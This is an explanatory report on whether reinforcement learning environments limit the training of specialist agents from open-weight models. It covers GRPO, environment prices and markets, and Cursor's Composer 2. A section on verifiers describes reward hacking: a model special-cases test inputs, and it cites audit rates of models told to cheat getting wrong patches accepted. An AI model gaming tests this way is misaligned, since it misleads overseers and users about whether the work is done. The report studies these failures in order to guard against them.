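# Are custom reinforcement learning environments the limit on turning open models into specialist agents?

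## How reinforcement learning makes an agent, and what a binding constraint is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting the program to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies use it to turn large language models, which generate text, into agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to what they return. Training can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and train further. A security firm or chemistry laboratory that wants a specialist agent therefore does not have to build a model from scratch, but it does need computing power, people who know how to run the training, and somewhere for the model to practise.

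That practice ground is an environment, and many people in the industry believe that good ones are now the scarce input. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, describe making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck. They warn that without good tasks, extra computing power may be wasted. Some of their interviewees sell environments, which is a reason to test the claim. Testing it requires explaining how the training works and defining what it means for one input among several to be the limit.

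### From a released model to an agent

Suppose a web shop's checkout applies a discount code twice, and two of the developer's tests for the final price fail. To turn this into a training exercise, an engineer saves a copy of the faulty code, writes an instruction ("customers are getting the discount twice, please fix it") and keeps the tests for scoring. The model opens files, searches for the pricing code, edits it, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. When it stops, the tests run, and the attempt scores 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

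One complete attempt is called a rollout. The training program has the model make a group of rollouts, say 16, each starting from an identical copy of the faulty shop. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. A few may find the real cause while the others edit the wrong file. The training program then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable, and moves on to another task.

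Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding agent from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes the same loop, which samples a problem, simulates a group of rollouts, and updates the weights according to the quality of the solutions. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes running the loop at large scale. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or about 25,000 attempts of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

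Reinforcement learning needs only a dependable way to recognise success, so nobody has to show the model a correct repair. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to imitate worked examples, which someone must first produce.

The environment is the files, software, simulated world or equipment the model acts in during training, and the actions it can take there. Here, it is the shop's code, the operating system and the commands the model may run. A task is one starting state and instruction inside an environment, plus a way to score the outcome. The verifier is the test, rule or judging model that scores the outcome. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, controls how much of the record so far it receives, and runs its loop of actions.

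Other writers define "environment" differently. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, include the scoring function in the environment, as the classical theory of reinforcement learning does. Prime Intellect's *Overview*, the documentation for an older version of a software library for building environments, uses the word for the whole package of tasks, harness and scoring. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines an environment as an executable set of rules, so a new task under the same rules is not a new environment. These differences affect how environments are counted. Barber and Denain note that a coding environment often holds a single task, whereas one imitation of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds. A claim that a company trained on a thousand environments is therefore hard to interpret without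 knowing which definition it uses.

### Why a group that all passes or all fails teaches nothing

The update needs a number for each rollout that expresses how much better or worse it did than expected. A widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the expectation from the group itself. The resulting number is the advantage, and *CoRPO* (2025) gives its simplest form, the score minus the group mean:

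A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_N) / N

Here r_i is the score of rollout i, and N is the number of rollouts in the group. When scores are only 1 or 0, the mean is the share of rollouts that passed, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) treats as a running estimate of the model's pass rate on that task. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the discount bug succeed. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If only one attempt succeeds, it gets about +0.94 and the others about −0.06, so each success is reinforced more strongly when successes are rarer.

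Many versions of the method also divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Cursor omits this step because, when every rollout in a group is equally correct, the division would turn trivial differences in behaviour into large updates.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all 16 pass, because every score then equals the mean of 1. In both cases the weights do not change and the computing time is wasted. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of N attempts avoids this by including at least one success and at least one failure. It is 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N, where p is the model's pass rate on the task.

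At a pass rate of 2%, the chance that all N attempts succeed is negligible, so a group is useful if it contains at least one success. The probability of that is 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%, for a group of 16. For a group of 64 it is about 73%, but the larger group takes four times as much compute. Even then the signal is weak, because, as *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* points out, an update near a zero pass rate depends on the one or two rollouts that happened to succeed. Xiaomi discards groups that all pass or all fail, which keeps them out of the update but doesn't save the compute used to generate them.

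A model must therefore sometimes solve a task before this kind of training can teach it to solve the task reliably. An environment full of tasks far too hard for the model is useless for training it until the model improves.

### Why long tasks are hard

Much specialist work consists of long-horizon tasks, which take tens to hundreds of dependent steps before anyone can score them. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes a t-step task with probability p^t. When p is 95%, the model finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time.

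*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) solves the same formula for length, to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success falls to one half. The answer is about 13 steps at 95% reliability per step, 69 at 99%, and over 690 at 99.9%. Small gains in per-step reliability can therefore multiply the length of job a model can finish.

The two calculations can be combined in training because the completion rate of a long task is the pass rate of its rollouts. The table gives the chance that a group of rollouts contains at least one success.

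| Task | Pass rate | Group of 16 | Group of 64 | Group of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps at 95% per step | 8% | 72% | 99% | over 99% |
| A task with a 2% pass rate | 2% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
| 100 steps at 95% per step | 0.6% | 9% | 32% | 53% |

At the group size Xiaomi used, doubling the length of a task that usually yields some training signal means it usually yields none. Each rollout also takes longer, and its final score is less informative. Cursor applies that score to every token the model produced in the rollout, so a successful run of a hundred steps reinforces the clumsy steps along with the good ones. These errors in credit average out only over many rollouts.

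The formula is only a baseline. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls independent error a useful null model that nobody has confirmed, and reports that runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault that led to failure typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record already contained evidence of the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

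The annotator was a model, and failed runs alone cannot show how often agents recover from errors. Still, the pattern suggests that long tasks depend heavily on noticing and repairing errors, and less on flawless steps than the formula implies. A model could practise this skill, provided its tasks run long enough for an early mistake to have consequences.

### What a usable environment needs

The loop requires conditions that an ordinary workplace does not provide. All rollouts in a group must start from the same state, or differences in their scores will reflect luck instead of behaviour. This is easy for the web shop, since a computer can restore a saved copy in moments. Cursor's platform can save and duplicate a whole running machine, including its memory, in the middle of an attempt. This is harder in the real world, where Li and colleagues say interaction is expensive, sometimes dangerous,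 and hard to reproduce.

The copies must also run at the same time. Cursor manages hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in a single cluster and can start more than 500 a second. A single instrument that takes a day per experiment would need 16 days to produce one group of 16.

The verifier matters too. One researcher told Barber and Denain that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the task as intended. In the web shop, a model might recognise the exact basket that the tests use and return the expected price for that basket alone. The tests would pass, but customers would still get the discount twice, and the update would make the model more likely to use this sort of trick again.

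Models can exploit the tests in well-known benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports with tests. An AI model told to cheat got the tests to accept a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix on 22.4% of the tasks. A stronger model, also told to cheat, did so on 57.8%, so the rate depends on the model as well as the tests.

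Rajan checked 873 successful rollouts from a set used to train an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests. Verifiers can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that did so.

Defending against reward hacking is possible but takes work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, rebuilds the program from the agent's source files before scoring it and alters public tests so that memorised answers fail. In a task about web page layout, it gives credit for an element only when every value is right, because otherwise a program that always printed the most common value would earn points without solving the task. Someone has to foresee each trick or catch it afterwards. Barber and Denain's interviewees ranked robustness against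 reward hacking above every other quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations".

Tasks need to be of suitable difficulty for the model. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One described a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30% as useful, since the model may become able to solve the hardest ones as training proceeds. The same interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so a set of tasks gets used up as the model improves. A task with a 0% pass rate may also be broken, and a builder can find out only by having another person try to solve it blind.

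Finally, the training has to resemble the job. Cursor trains its model with tools that match those in its product, in environments that copy real user sessions. By contrast, a laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that the many hastily generated, buggy imitations of websites on the market were useless. Li and colleagues add that methods for checking correctness are fairly mature, while methods for measuring an environment's fidelity, diversity and complexity are not, so a buyer can more easily find out whether a task works than whether it will help.

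### What it means for one input to be the limit

Economists who advise governments on growth face a similar question. A poor country lacks roads, schools, credit and much else, and they have to work out which shortage is holding it back. They call that shortage the binding constraint. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, stress that this judgement is always relative. Education limits growth only where it is scarcer than the other things that have to work alongside it. Many countries expanded schooling enormously and saw little growth from it.

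Building a specialist agent takes four main inputs: the weights of the starting model, computing power, environments with their tasks and verifiers, and skilled labour. An input is the binding constraint if adding more of it would improve the agent's results most, while adding more of the others would change little. If doubling the computing power and doubling the environments would each bring a moderate gain, neither is binding, however expensive or difficult they are to obtain.

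In the extreme case, an agent's success rate equals the lowest rate that any of the four inputs could support if the others were unlimited. Suppose the weights could support 80%, labour 75%, computing power 70% and environments 40%. The agent then succeeds 40% of the time, and spending more on computing power is a waste. Better environments raise its success rate until it reaches 70%, when computing power becomes the limit and improving the environments further doesn't help. With the same model and machines, a company might find environments that support 90% in coding, where public projects come with their own tests, and 20% in laboratory work. When inputs complement one another in this way, the binding constraint can differ between domains and change within a domain from one year to the next.

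Real inputs are less rigid, but the training loop still links them. Training with more computing power can use up more tasks. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, and under that rule a hundred updates at Xiaomi's batch size would use 156,800 prompts. Up to a point, more computing power can also make up for tasks that are badly matched to the model. For example, a group of 64 attempts at a task may include a success when a group of 16 had none.

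The starting weights matter because a task the model never solves gives no training signal. How much they matter is in dispute. Plyusov and colleagues describe evidence that reinforcement learning mostly concentrates a model on solutions it could already reach, and that trained models sometimes do worse than their untrained versions when both get very many tries. If reinforcement learning did only this, the starting model would set a limit that no environment could raise. But Cursor reports that its own model's average result and best result over several tries both rose during training. Plyusov and colleagues call the question open.

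Skilled labour is hard to separate from environments as a constraint, because making environments requires it. Barber and Denain heard that it is not especially hard to find experts to write tasks, but it is hard to manage them and check their work. A shortage of environments may therefore come from a shortage of people who can tell good tasks from bad ones.

### Signs that environments are the binding constraint

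Santos and Hani take four tests from the method that Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner developed in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (2008). All four also apply to agents, though none is conclusive on its own.

The most direct test is to add environments, hold everything else fixed, and see whether results improve. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately varied the number of environments, tasks, and rollouts per task. For their 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, the fitted curves imply that doubling the environments removes about 24% of the reducible error (on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 15% for doubling the tasks and 7% for doubling the rollouts. Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments, which shows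 that the two are complements.

Real variety counted most. With the number of environments fixed at 64, spreading them over eight code repositories instead of one raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%. The models were small by current standards. Doubling the number of environments may also cost far more than doubling the number of rollouts. He et al. don't claim that environments dominate everywhere, because on software repair the best budgets for environments and for tasks grew at nearly the same rate.

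The gains from adding environments shrink as their number grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), going from no training environments to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller improvements after the first 500. Part of the early rise may come from having any training at all. *EnvFactory* (2026) found a similar flattening with fewer than a hundred environments. The binding constraint can therefore change from environments to something else as a builder goes from fifty environments to a thousand.

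If environments are the binding constraint, builders should also be willing to pay a lot for one more. Quoted prices commonly run from $200 to $2,000 per task, but a task can be expensive just because it takes a lot of work to make. The value of an additional good environment to the buyer is a better measure. Total spending is a poor guide to that value, because it can be small even in a severe shortage if sellers can't expand. One founder told Barber and Denain that the firm's revenue was limited only by the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality.

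People also try to work around a constraint that limits them. Here, the workarounds include distillation, which trains one model on the outputs or recorded rollouts of another, and having AI models write the environments. Such attempts show that the shortage is real, but if a workaround succeeds with few resources, the shortage is no longer a binding constraint. Judging whether it still binds therefore requires knowing what resources the workaround took and how good the resulting agent was.

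The last test is to look at who does well without the scarce input. Hahn's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels are common and hippopotamuses are not, which suggests that a lack of water limits animal life there. If custom environments are the limit, good agents should be common in fields that need few of them and rare in fields that need many. A strong agent in a field where hardly anyone has built environments would count against the idea, unless it had learned from a model that someone else trained in such environments.

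Hahn doubts that the camels are sufficient evidence, because the obstacles that slow existing firms may differ from those that prevent new firms from forming. The same doubt applies to agents. A large AI company with its own environment builders may be limited more by computing power than by environments, while a hospital or small laboratory with a free model and rented machines may never start a training run.

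## What AI companies pay for training environments

High prices for training environments would be one sign that a shortage of them limits agents. The companies that train the most capable models buy environments, mostly from small specialist firms, and enough prices are public to check whether they are high.

### Prices for tasks, websites and contracts

The contracts are confidential, so much of the evidence comes from interviews. Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees work at environment startups, at the largest AI companies and at "neolabs", younger firms such as Cursor that train their own models. Half spoke to the interviewers and half answered in writing. The sellers among them gain from high prices, but a researcher at a buyer gave the same price range per task as they did.

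*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the big AI companies buy environments. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许, July 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a discussion among the firm's analysts.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A typical task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
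| A high-quality software task, mid-2026 | $10,000 or more | 许 |
| A working copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A supplier's contract | often six or seven figures per quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

Website copies are a modest expense for a large company. Sellers hire overseas developers to rebuild the pages of sites such as DoorDash, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. At $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million, and the buyer can reuse them for later models.

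Tasks can cost far more in total because training uses so many. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks, while Xiaomi used 1,568 in every update of its model. A company training at that scale must reuse the tasks it buys or get most of them more cheaply.

The premium for exclusive rights is harder to interpret. A seller who could have sold the same task to four or five companies has to charge four or five times as much for exclusive rights to make up for the lost sales. But Kourabi and Patel say most sellers concentrate on one to three customers. If those sellers could not have found more, buyers are paying part of the premium to keep the task away from competitors.

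### Why tasks are expensive to make

Much of the price goes to experts for their time. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers of expert labour to AI companies, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. If a task seller paid out the same share, a $2,000 task would cover a little over three hours of a $400-an-hour lawyer's work, and a $200 task would cover 20 minutes. In that time, someone has to invent the task, solve it and check the scoring.

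Sellers say that money alone doesn't solve their main problem, which one founder described to Barber and Denain as "maintaining quality while scaling". A researcher worried that contractors might secretly have a chatbot do the work. Checking for this takes people who know both the profession and how current models tend to behave, and interviewees said such people are hard to find. The supply of good tasks may therefore grow slowly even when buyers offer to pay more.

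Sellers' profits are a rough measure of how severe the shortage is, because sellers could charge far more than their costs if buyers were competing hard for a fixed supply. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子. Those margins leave little room for a large scarcity premium, although Mercor sells many kinds of expert work and only recently added environments.

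Halluminate, which builds simulated financial work, may be in a stronger position. Its chief executive says the company is profitable, with annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Revenue of $50 million would be over $5 million for each of its nine employees, though the company also relies on outside experts, so this figure overstates what each employee produces. Still, buyers may be short of good financial environments even if they have enough expert labour in general.

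### Mechanize's argument for paying more

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that AI companies should pay much more per task. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells software engineering environments and would profit if buyers agreed. They reason that tasks and computing power complement each other. A poor task wastes the computing power used on it, so a company that will spend thousands of dollars running a model on a task gains little by saving a few hundred on the task itself.

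They estimated the cost of that computing power from the length of rollouts. In August 2025, they were seeing rollouts of around 100,000 tokens on the most advanced tasks. Lengths had been growing fivefold per year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 output at the time, one such rollout costs $7.50. They assumed groups of 64 rollouts, which cost $480. If the company uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. With 100,000-token rollouts, the total is $480, close to the $500 they recommended as a minimum price at the time.

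The most doubtful assumption is that computing power should be valued at the API price, which outside customers pay to use a model. Erdil and colleagues treat this price as the opportunity cost, because computing power used for training could have served paying customers. They are right if the company's machines are full and every rollout displaces a sale at the list price. But the company gives up much less if the machines would otherwise stand idle, or if it would have to cut prices to sell more. The API price also includes profit. 许 reports that SemiAnalysis's analysts put the gross margin on leading companies' API sales at over 85% in 2026. If that margin applied here, the direct cost would be less than 15% of the price, or less than $360 per task instead of $2,400.

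Anthropic's accounts lend the opportunity-cost argument some support. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. A company that puts most of its computing power into research presumably values that research at least as highly as the extra sales it could make instead. A hospital training an open-weight model on rented machines has no API customers to turn away, so its computing cost is the rent.

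The calculation also simplifies by pricing every token as output. Much of a coding agent's record is files and error messages that it reads, and API providers usually charge less for input than for output. On the other hand, the agent may have to process the same material again at later steps, and the calculation omits the computing power needed to update the weights.

The other assumptions also make a large difference. Xiaomi's run had far smaller groups (16) and shorter rollouts (about 130,000 tokens) than Mechanize assumed. Five uses per task may be too many if the model soon masters it, or too few if researchers keep using it in experiments. The table shows the effect of changing the assumptions one at a time and then all together.

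| Change to the calculation | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|
| No change | $2,400 |
| Rollouts of 130,000 tokens | $624 |
| Groups of 16 | $600 |
| One use instead of five | $480 |
| Computing power at 15% of the API price | $360 |
| All four changes | about $5 |

A company with the longest tasks and full machines could be near the top of the table, and a small firm training briefly on short tasks could be near the bottom, so the last row is not a forecast for any particular company.

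Even if computing power does cost $2,400 per task, whether a company should spend a similar amount on the task itself depends on how much quality the extra money buys. Suppose 60% of $100 tasks turn out to be useful, compared with 90% of $1,000 tasks. If the company spends $2,400 on computing power for every task, useful or not, each useful task costs about $4,170 in total with the $100 tasks and $3,780 with the $1,000 tasks, so the expensive tasks are the better purchase. If computing power costs $360 per task, the totals are about $770 and $1,510, and the cheap tasks are the better purchase.

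Buyers can also limit the waste by running a few trial rollouts and dropping tasks that the model always or never passes. This would not catch a task with a flawed verifier, because a model that cheats on it may have an ordinary pass rate. Flawed verifiers also do more damage than wasting computing power, so the argument for paying more is strongest for verifiers.

Erdil and colleagues predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. The prices in 许's report suggest that the best software tasks cost more than that by mid-2026. But a longer, harder task takes more hours to write, so it would cost more even if the shortage were not getting worse.

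### The bill for computing power is much larger

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Writers on the industry, including Barber and Denain, often cite this figure, but Anthropic may not have spent that amount.

Anthropic's spending on computing power is better documented. On 26 October 2026, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its first public sale of shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts third-quarter compute spending at nearly $10 billion.

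If Anthropic spent the whole $1 billion, that would be about a twentieth of what it spent on computing power and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Research spending alone is a fairer comparison, because serving the finished model to customers requires no new environments. Downing says that most of the first-half bill went on research and development, which means at least $4.5 billion. Half of the $1 billion, to cover the same six months, would be at most about a ninth of that.

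The wider industry shows a similar imbalance. According to 许, SemiAnalysis estimated that the leading AI companies' data budgets would exceed $10 billion in 2026, though those budgets can cover much besides environments. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing alone.

The small share of AI companies' budgets that goes to environments is some evidence against the idea that environments are the limit. If a company could get good environments by spending more, and found them more useful than extra machines, it would shift its budget towards them until the advantage disappeared. The small share may mean that another good environment is worth little. It may also mean that companies can't find enough good ones to buy, as the sellers' complaints about quality control suggest.

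### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes a view some people held during 2025, that AI would leap ahead once companies replaced their poor environments with good ones. Companies had been improving their environments all along, so the improvements had already contributed to the trend that forecasters extend. Progress would fall below its usual rate without a steady supply of such advances, though the people working on each one may think it is large enough to beat the trend.

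Greenblatt argued that better environments would bring a jump only if companies had been neglecting an unusually good investment, and he saw little public evidence that they had. Even if companies had only recently begun to take environments seriously, the people and money would have to come from other work that was probably not much less useful. He also doubted that AI models would suddenly become able to build good environments by themselves, and expected their help to grow gradually.

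If companies could get nearly the same benefit from other work, environments are not what limits them, however much they contribute. Greenblatt expected environment quality to drive a substantial part of progress, although he guessed it would not be the most important factor. His argument does not show which factor is. Companies also improve their algorithms and add computing power every year, so one could equally say that the trend already includes those gains.

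He doesn't think companies should spend little, either. He suggests that a sensible price for an environment could be within a factor of ten of the computing cost of training on it, which is close to Mechanize's reasoning. But he estimates that cost at $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each.

A commenter on Redwood Research's post said this estimate was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred, because a run might make 100 updates with around 100 rollouts in each. That would be 10,000 rollouts, costing $1,000 to $10,000 at the same prices. The objection holds if the model uses one environment for the whole run, as it might with a spreadsheet program that supports hundreds of tasks. If every update uses new coding tasks, each with its own environment, the 10,000 rollouts are spread across all of those tasks, and the cost per task is far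 lower.

### The market at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all of them new and with fewer than 20 employees. Investors put much more money into the business over the rest of the year. Deeptune, which simulates office work, raised $43 million in March, and Mercor agreed to buy it four months later (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). AfterQuery, which sells training data, was valued at $300 million in April and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September, according to 钛媒体's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, a Chinese account of the industry.

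Some investors in environment builders work for the AI companies that buy environments. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Bespoke Labs, which is betting that agents need better training environments more than bigger models. Researchers from the same three companies invested in Halluminate. These investors know what training lacks better than most investors do, but they are betting that the sellers will grow, which could happen even if environments are only one of several useful inputs.

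Plans for future spending have grown too. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a startup that pays professionals to recreate their jobs as simulations. It also mentions a plan by micro1, another training firm, to spend $1 billion on company data for building practice environments. Like the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed, this is intended spending, and it would pay for raw material as well as finished environments.

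Revenue figures are firmer but usually cover more than environments. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models, according to 茄子. That total includes payments for experts who grade models' answers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, and notes that there is no separate figure for environments. Scale AI, another large data supplier, said in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved environments.

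Large buyers have tried to cut their costs. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, often as their first customer, because it wants environments to become an interchangeable product with falling prices. Investors cover young suppliers' losses, so a buyer may pay less than an environment costs to make. OpenAI, which Kourabi and Patel say spends more on data than Anthropic, was building its own team of experts to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Barber and Denain heard that companies also build environments themselves to keep their training priorities secret. Companies pay for this in-house work through salaries, so their payments to suppliers are only part of what they spend.

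*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese technology publication 硅星人, reports that by November 2026, AI companies in China had begun to calculate the return on the data they bought and to blacklist suppliers whose data turned out to be poor. They also ran ablations, training with and without a batch of data to see how much it helped. A record of a real user's actions could still cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a workplace task about 10,000 yuan.

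### What prices can show

An AI company can spend heavily on environments even if they are not the binding constraint. Its total spending is also not enough to work out how many environments it has. Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion could buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Spending can also rise because models improve. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that the complexity of its environments has to roughly double every six to eight months for them to remain useful to the most advanced models. An AI company that needs increasingly complex environments pays more each year just to keep its training going.

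Chinese buyers' ablations test the value of additional data more directly than spending figures do. An AI company with idle machines and no suitable tasks left would be stronger evidence of a shortage than any invoice. So would a price that kept rising for tasks of the same length, difficulty and quality.

The market evidence also covers the largest AI companies better than it covers specialist firms with open-weight models. Halluminate told Shao that four of the five leading American companies with closed models are paying customers and that selling to other businesses is not a priority. A smaller model could still learn from tasks that are now too easy for the best models, so a specialist may not need the most expensive ones. But if a large AI company bought exclusive rights to the easier tasks, the specialist can't buy them and has to build its own.

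## Cursor's Composer, a coding agent built on an open-weight model

A company that wants a specialist agent doesn't have to buy environments if its field already produces the material to build them. Coding does, and Cursor used that material to turn an open-weight model into a commercial coding agent. It released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, both built on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

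Cursor first sold a code editor that ran other companies' models. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital interviews Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which ran the model during training. Cassano explains why Cursor began training its own models by comparing a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space. If all the space goes to software engineering inside Cursor, a smaller and cheaper model can do the work. Cursor started from an open model because that was the quickest way to get a useful product to customers.

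### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, because it sends the token through only a few of its many component networks. Running it therefore takes much less computation than its full size suggests. Cursor used the weights through Fireworks under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) quotes.

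To choose an open model to build on, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5 on knowledge of programming, keeping track of a file through many edits, and predicting the text of Cursor's own private code. DeepSeek V3.2 did best at tracking files and predicting code. Kimi K2.5 scored highest on programming knowledge, with 83.2% against DeepSeek's 68.9%, and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor deliberately ignored how well the models already worked as coding agents, because reinforcement learning can change that drastically.

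The first phase of training was further pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, mostly code. Cassano says the amount was almost on the scale of training a model from scratch. The model then went through a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

Cursor then trained the model with reinforcement learning in copies of real Cursor sessions, using the product's own tools. Some of those tools depend on Cursor's servers, so the company ran a second copy of the servers for training. When a rollout grew too long for the model to take in at once, the model wrote a summary of its progress and continued from that. The final reward also covered the summaries, so the model learned to write useful ones. Cassano says the model can take in 200,000 tokens at a time but worked through millions in some training rollouts.

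Cursor rewarded good style and clear communication as well as correct code, and penalised the model for faults such as leaving items on its own to-do list unfinished. A length penalty encouraged quick answers to easy requests while leaving room for long work on hard ones. Engineers also had to watch for bad habits. For example, the model sometimes began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal.

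### How much the training improved the model

Cursor tested the finished model on two public benchmarks and one of its own. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of bug reports from public projects in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks. CursorBench comes from Cursor engineers' working sessions. The table gives scores in percent. Scores in brackets are Moonshot's own results for Kimi K2.5, and the rest come from tests in Cursor's harness.

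| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 47.3 (50.8) | 65.1 (73.0) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Gain in Cursor's harness | 25.3 | 14.4 | 8.6 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2) and below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9), both leading models at the time. Its gain over Kimi K2.5 was largest on the test most like its training. The 8.6-point gain on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears if one uses Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5, which suggests that part of it came from Composer 2's familiarity with Cursor's tools. That familiarity helps Cursor's customers, who use the same tools, but someone who wanted a model to fix bugs using other tools would have gained less.

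CursorBench tasks also require larger code changes than public benchmarks do. The reference solution changes a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Verified. The requests are shorter, with a median of 390 characters, compared with medians of 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, a user complains that the second and third attempts at an operation succeeded, yet the program still reported failure after three attempts. The fault is in a separate tool that converts the code to an older form of the language, and the logs contain unrelated, misleading warnings. A model trained only on small, fully described bugs would be poorly prepared for this task.

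Cursor wrote CursorBench and chose what counts as success, so its results deserve more caution than those from public benchmarks. A private test is also fair only if its material stays out of the training data. According to handyai's newsletter post *Model Drop*, an old copy of Cursor's code accidentally got into the training data of a later model, Grok 4.5, and Cursor withdrew that model's CursorBench scores.

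### Evidence that the weights also limit the result

The scores for Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 cannot show how much of the gain came from further pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. Cursor studied the link between these two training stages on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. It gave copies of the model a small, medium or large amount of further pretraining, then the same brief fine-tuning and an identical reinforcement learning run.

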